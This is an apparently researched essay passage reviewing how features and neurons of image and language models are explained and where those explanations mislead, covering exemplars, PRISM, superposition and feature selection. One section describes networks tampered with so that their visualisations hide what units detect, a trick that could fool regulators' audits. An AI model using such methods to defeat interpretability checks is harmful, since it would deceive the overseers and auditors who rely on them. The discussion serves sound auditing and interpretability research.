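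No study seems to have compared words alone, pictures alone and the two together as descriptions of a unit or a whole model. The SySLLM study compared text with video but didn't combine them, and DEXTER's participants judged its pictures and its reports in separate tasks. *Evaluation of Human Understandability of Global Model Explanations* (2023) tested written explanations of a decision tree that estimates the risk of heart disease. Most participants preferred global explanations to local ones, but that comparison didn't test the effect of format.

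### How a combination could help or harm

Combining words and pictures could help because readers can check each against the other. Suppose a written explanation mentions a cloudy area at the base of the left lung, but the saliency map highlights the right shoulder. A reader who notices the conflict has a reason to doubt the network's suggestion, even without knowing which part is wrong. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing pairs of explanations so that each compensates for likely misreadings of the other.

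Two explanations may take more effort to read than one, but the evidence for this is weak. Doctors spent 43.1 seconds on an image with both formats, 42.8 seconds with text alone, and 36.0 seconds with no explanation. In the health study, some people found the combination overwhelming at first, but most did not.

A more serious concern is that a picture could make a false sentence look better supported, so that the two together mislead people more than the sentence alone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations increased people's reliance on an AI system mostly when its prediction was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation,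 although their confidence rose.

The data support both accounts, under different conditions. Text tends to make readers more likely to agree with advice, whether or not it is right. A picture can counteract this if it gives readers separate evidence they can judge. Kayser and colleagues' participants could judge such evidence because they had medical training and the X-ray in front of them. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people were more likely to question an AI system's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted. When both explanations were wrong, they could reinforce each other's effect.

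Highlights did not reduce over-reliance in the tutoring study, perhaps partly because GPT-4 produced them and the written reasoning in response to the same prompt. A mistaken verdict would probably have affected both. In the X-ray study, the researchers computed the saliency maps from the image classifier, while a separate component wrote the text. The studies differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

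People seem willing to check when they have something to check against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Participants overwhelmingly named the underlying documents as the most useful source, whether or not they also saw a written explanation. Those who said they relied less on the AI system tended to use the documents more.

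For a unit in an image model, the closest equivalent to those documents is a set of exemplars. But exemplars are a weaker check than a doctor's X-ray when a program wrote the description from the same images. It might be better to pair them with a description obtained by steering, as in Ferrando and colleagues' work, because such a description doesn't depend on the exemplars.

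## What do these summaries leave out or get wrong?

Exemplars are the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, so they don't show what the unit does at lower activations. Any description that a person or program bases on them leaves this out too.

### Below the top of the range

Suppose, as an invented example, that a unit in an image classifier has an activation above 2 on 2,000 photographs:

| Activation | Photographs | Pizzas | Clocks | Other things |
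|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 80 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 to 6 | 400 | 120 | 220 | 60 |
| 2 to 4 | 1,500 | 300 | 700 | 500 |

Only 490 of the 2,000 photographs show pizzas, while 945 show clocks, but the top 15 exemplars would all be pizzas, so "pizza" would be the obvious description. If the average activation in each row is the midpoint of its range, the 20 photographs that activate the unit most account for about 2.5% of its total activation across all 2,000.

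Real units probably behave like this to some degree, since people's predictions get much worse when the test photographs are less extreme than the exemplars. The explanation of a neuron can also change with the dataset, which Shone and Dunlap mention among the usual objections to studying single neurons. In a collection with no pictures of food, for example, the same unit would look like a clock detector.

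The obvious remedy is to show a few examples from each part of the range and the number of inputs that fall in each part. How many weaker activations the examples need to cover depends on how much those activations affect the output. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

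That is somewhat reassuring about the weakest activations, but not about the usual exemplars. The top 3% of a million activations is 30,000, and a page of 20 examples shows only the very strongest of these. The result also depends on the model and on which parts of it are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one permanently active part of the model untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that, with that part included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. For the same rise in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% and the largest 21.5%.

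### One phrase for several things

Even someone who has seen the whole range may not be able to fit it into one phrase. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each feature of a language model five descriptions. Their system works in three steps:

1. It takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of the feature's activations, instead of only the strongest few.
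2. A second model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program sorts the excerpts into five groups.
3. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and describes what they share.

PRISM then measures how similar the five descriptions are. If they are very similar, the feature probably has one function. An OpenAI catalogue had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to only one thing. PRISM's descriptions of the same neuron included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

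Kopf and colleagues tested the descriptions with their own text version of the CoSy benchmark, which uses generated passages instead of generated images. A score of 0.5 still means chance performance. The table compares PRISM with an earlier method that gives one description per feature.

| Features | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
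| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column makes PRISM look better than it is, because PRISM had five attempts and the earlier method had one. As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's real descriptions. PRISM's best scored well above that, at 0.85, so at least one of its five descriptions usually contains real information. But PRISM's five descriptions averaged only 0.65, which suggests that several are wrong or too vague, because a text about any of a neuron's true functions should activate it. For sparse autoencoder features, PRISM did no better than the earlier method.

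PRISM also produces five descriptions whether a feature has one function or ten. It measures how mixed a feature is by comparing words, and "pizza" and "clock" have little in common, so it would count the invented unit as mixed. But the unit might detect a single visual pattern, a disc with lines running out from the centre. The only check against human judgement came from one of the researchers, who labelled six features.

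Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by cause and effect instead of by topic. They trace which earlier neurons produced each activation and how later parts of the model used it, and call each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more effect than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Leaving tornadoes out of the neuron's description would make little difference on average, but the description would be wrong whenever the text was about a tornado.

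### How features combine, and what they do

A perfect description of every feature would still leave out how the features work together. For example, two classifiers might both use a feature for sleds and a feature for snow, but one outputs "dog sled" only when both are active, and the other when either is. Their lists of features would be identical, but they would classify a picture of a sled on a beach differently.

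The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* identifies the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, which makes a list seem sufficient. This assumption requires the model's basic components to be meaningful to people, and the essay points out that they might not be.

Separate descriptions of features are also more useful if the features' effects add up, and they don't always. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of directions that could each steer a language model towards a different task. Adding both steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt also trained a single direction that produced a different task at each of four strengths. Because these directions came from training, the experiments show that a model can combine directions in unexpected ways, not that its ordinary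 features usually do. They are still a good reason to test features together before relying on separate descriptions of them.

Connections between features are hard to read from a model's weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that a large weight can join two features that are never active at the same time, so the weight suggests a function that the model never uses. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens. The graphs described earlier avoid this problem, but each covers only one prompt.

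A description based on exemplars can also miss what a unit does to the output, as with the neuron that adds the word "John". Cammarata describes a neuron in Qwen3-32B that responded to the *Titanic* and seemed to respond to unrelated things as well. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". It looked mixed because the program that labelled it used only the preceding text.

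### Pictures that misrepresent the network

A network may also process synthetic images differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately altered networks to show how large this difference can be.

Researchers added a unit to Inception v1 that received signals from two existing units, one for feathers and one for doughnuts. They also added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images. It blocked the doughnut signal when the input was a photograph and the feather signal when the input was synthetic, so the new unit responded to feathers in photographs and doughnuts in synthetic images. Activation maximisation starts from random noise, which doesn't look like a photograph, so it produced a picture of doughnuts. Anyone looking at that picture would think the unit detected doughnuts, although it did not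 respond to them in any real photograph.

The same method let the researchers swap the pictures of a whole layer, or replace them with the *Mona Lisa*, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needed no classifier, gave each unit an extra component with a threshold so high that no photograph in the training set reached it. Synthetic images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they passed the threshold and the extra component determined the picture. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet then had nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy.

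Both methods require someone to tamper with the network. A company could do this to a model it gives a regulator, and Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on synthetic images. For everyone else, it matters more whether ordinary networks have a similar problem.

The researchers made a synthetic image for each output class of an unaltered Inception v1. They compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. A score of 1 means the activations were as similar as those for two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they were no more similar than those for photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for photographs of pizzas as to those for the synthetic cat.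 The similarity increased only in the last third.

Some difference is harmless, since a picture can show a cat's features without a photograph's texture. But the mismatch extended into layers that respond to parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should activate in much the same way as a photograph of a cat. The test covered one network, its output units, and the 2017 recipe for synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running it on any new method, but add that passing would not prove a method reliable.

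### What the highest and lowest points can't tell anyone

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits that apply to any method of this kind. Suppose someone knows the input that activates a unit most, the input that activates it least, and the activation for each. They now have to predict the activation *f*(*x*) for a new input *x*. One safe guess is the halfway point, which can never be wrong by more than

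(*f*max − *f*min) / 2.

The researchers proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two pictures guarantees a smaller error. The pictures can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Pictures of the inputs that activate a unit most and least don't show how it responds to other inputs. Suppose two units both reach their highest activation, 10, on the same picture of feathers, and their lowest, 0, on the same picture of a blank wall. For nearly any picture of a bird, the first unit has an activation of 9 and the second has an activation of 1. The feathers and the wall would be the summary for both units, so a reader couldn't tell from it that they respond differently to birds.

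Knowing more about the function helps little. The result still holds if the network has been trained to fit data, or if the function always rises when its inputs rise. The pictures guarantee accurate predictions only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. If a function can't change quickly between similar inputs, the pictures can at least show whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

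The proof concerns the worst case. Synthetic images may still be useful for the networks people actually train, and participants in the two-choice studies did use them to predict activations better than chance. The proof also assumes that the viewer sees only the two extremes. Adding examples from the middle of the range would let the viewer immediately tell the two bird units apart.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to suggest ideas, not to confirm them, and always showing real examples beside the images. Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone with access to the network can manipulate the real examples too. VITAL, the 2025 method, addresses part of the problem with synthetic images by matching the activations of real images instead of aiming for extreme ones.

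A more recent example is the neuron in Inception v1 that seemed to respond to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports Cammarata's explanation that ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that optimisation tended to add whiskers and fur to the synthetic image, whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team adjusted the penalties so that the image followed the activations of real photographs more closely, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. They concluded that it detects V shapes, including foxes' faces, jets of flame and the noses of cars, and that round things suppress it.

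### Are units mixed, or do they only look mixed?

That neuron was one of the best-known pieces of evidence for superposition, and the argument about it affects how much a short description can ever tell people. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theory, which rests on geometry. In a list of 100 numbers, only 100 directions can be at exact right angles to each other, but many more can be almost at right angles. If only a few features are active at a time, a network can give each one its own direction with only slight interference between them. Unrelated features then share neurons simply because they rarely occur together, so the things that activate a neuron have no common theme to describe.

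A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, however. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes of polysemanticity, one of which needs only two neurons. For example, one feature might raise the activation of both neurons, while another raises the first neuron's and lowers the second's. Each neuron responds to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, so the network doesn't need superposition to represent them.

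Cammarata attributes some of the apparent disorder in neurons to recursive generalization, in which a neuron repeatedly generalises what it detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron arbitrary. Cammarata blames the rest of the disorder on weak tools and on faults in older network designs. After changes to the design of Inception v1 that kept its size and training data the same, Cammarata judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

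If a network runs short of neurons, superposition predicts that it will combine unrelated things, while Cammarata expects each neuron to cover a broader category. According to Leiphone, Cammarata cut one layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten were still easy to interpret, and one covered the curves and rings that ten separate neurons had detected before. This is good evidence for Cammarata's view in that layer, but the layer mostly detects curves, so it had few unrelated things to combine. A language model that has to store thousands of separate facts would be a harder test.

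Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and roughly 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one side of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The two sides can have different functions, as with a neuron that responds to V shapes on one side and round things on the other. The 90% is therefore a share of poles, not whole neurons. If the two sides of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9).

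Cammarata describes these audits as preliminary and says that the number depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Including weaker activations mostly adds related topics. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata also examined a few small samples more closely and found that, among strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This doesn't mean that 97% of them have only one job, since a neuron can have several jobs without being an arbitrary mixture.

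Other evidence supports part of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Tigges and colleagues wrote descriptions of neurons that let a language model tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The non-activating passages in that test were random, though, so many descriptions that were too vague would still have passed. A stricter test replaced neurons' strong activations with predictions based on their descriptions. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neurons off.

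The replies have been mixed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate doesn't directly contradict Cammarata, because a person could understand most neurons individually and still know very little about what they do together.

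More specific objections concern the measurements. inneratom-ai studied two models that send each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, and found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this sorting. The neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the same tokens. Tigges and colleagues studied a model that also sorts tokens, but inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire researchers used, and suggests trying nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that works only on ordinary text would fail when people most need a warning.

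Studies of image models also give reasons for doubt. In the studies that used the two-choice task, people found the newest designs slightly harder to interpret than Inception v1, and the automated version gave lower scores to more accurate classifiers. These results count against Cammarata's view, reported by Leiphone, that better models are easier to interpret. But the studies compared existing networks and showed only the usual exemplars, so they don't refute the results from the redesigned Inception v1. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on single neurons in AlexNet were less complete and harder to interpret than those based on combinations of neurons. AlexNet is an old design, however, and Cammarata expects old designs to be messy.

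Both sides may be right about different parts of a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a language model's layers read and update, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The argument is based on theory and small models rather than measurements of large ones.

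The dispute matters less to someone reading a summary than it might seem. If Cammarata is right about the "iy" neuron, there is a sensible reason why it responds to "do it yourself", but readers still wouldn't expect that from the label "iy". Under either theory, the neuron needs a longer description or several examples. The theories differ on whether a better description exists.

### Which features get shown

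A summary of a large model can show only a few of its features, and whoever chooses them strongly influences what readers conclude. If only 1% of 100,000 features were easy to understand, that would still be 1,000 features, enough to fill an article or web page.

Hand-picked cases can also make a network look worse than it is. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and others published a circuit from Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and this became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now writes that it was "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw", and knows of no second published example. Leiphone reports that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including dogs and cars. The *Titanic* and "iy" neurons are also hand-picked, so they illustrate Cammarata's theory but don't show how often it holds.

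A search can produce a misleading example even when nobody chooses it for effect. Suppose researchers check 10,000 units for one that detects deception, using a test that wrongly accepts 1% of units. About 100 will pass by chance, and the best of these may look convincing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related mistake in brain research, where some analyses produced misleadingly large correlations because they weren't independent of each other. The equivalent here is to pick the units with the highest scores and report those same scores as evidence. Scoring the chosen units again on new inputs would remove the advantage from luck. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how many impressive cases turn up when there is nothing to find.

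A random sample gives a fairer impression of the whole model, though a small one can still be quite inaccurate. If 30 randomly chosen features were all clear, up to about 10% of the model's features could still be unclear, at 95% confidence. Goodfire has published browsable collections of neurons with both the essay and the technical paper, so readers can at least choose their own examples.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare features. If five features out of 100,000 were involved in deception, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 99.5% of the time. An auditor therefore has to search for such features deliberately, and should report how many candidates they checked and how many failed.
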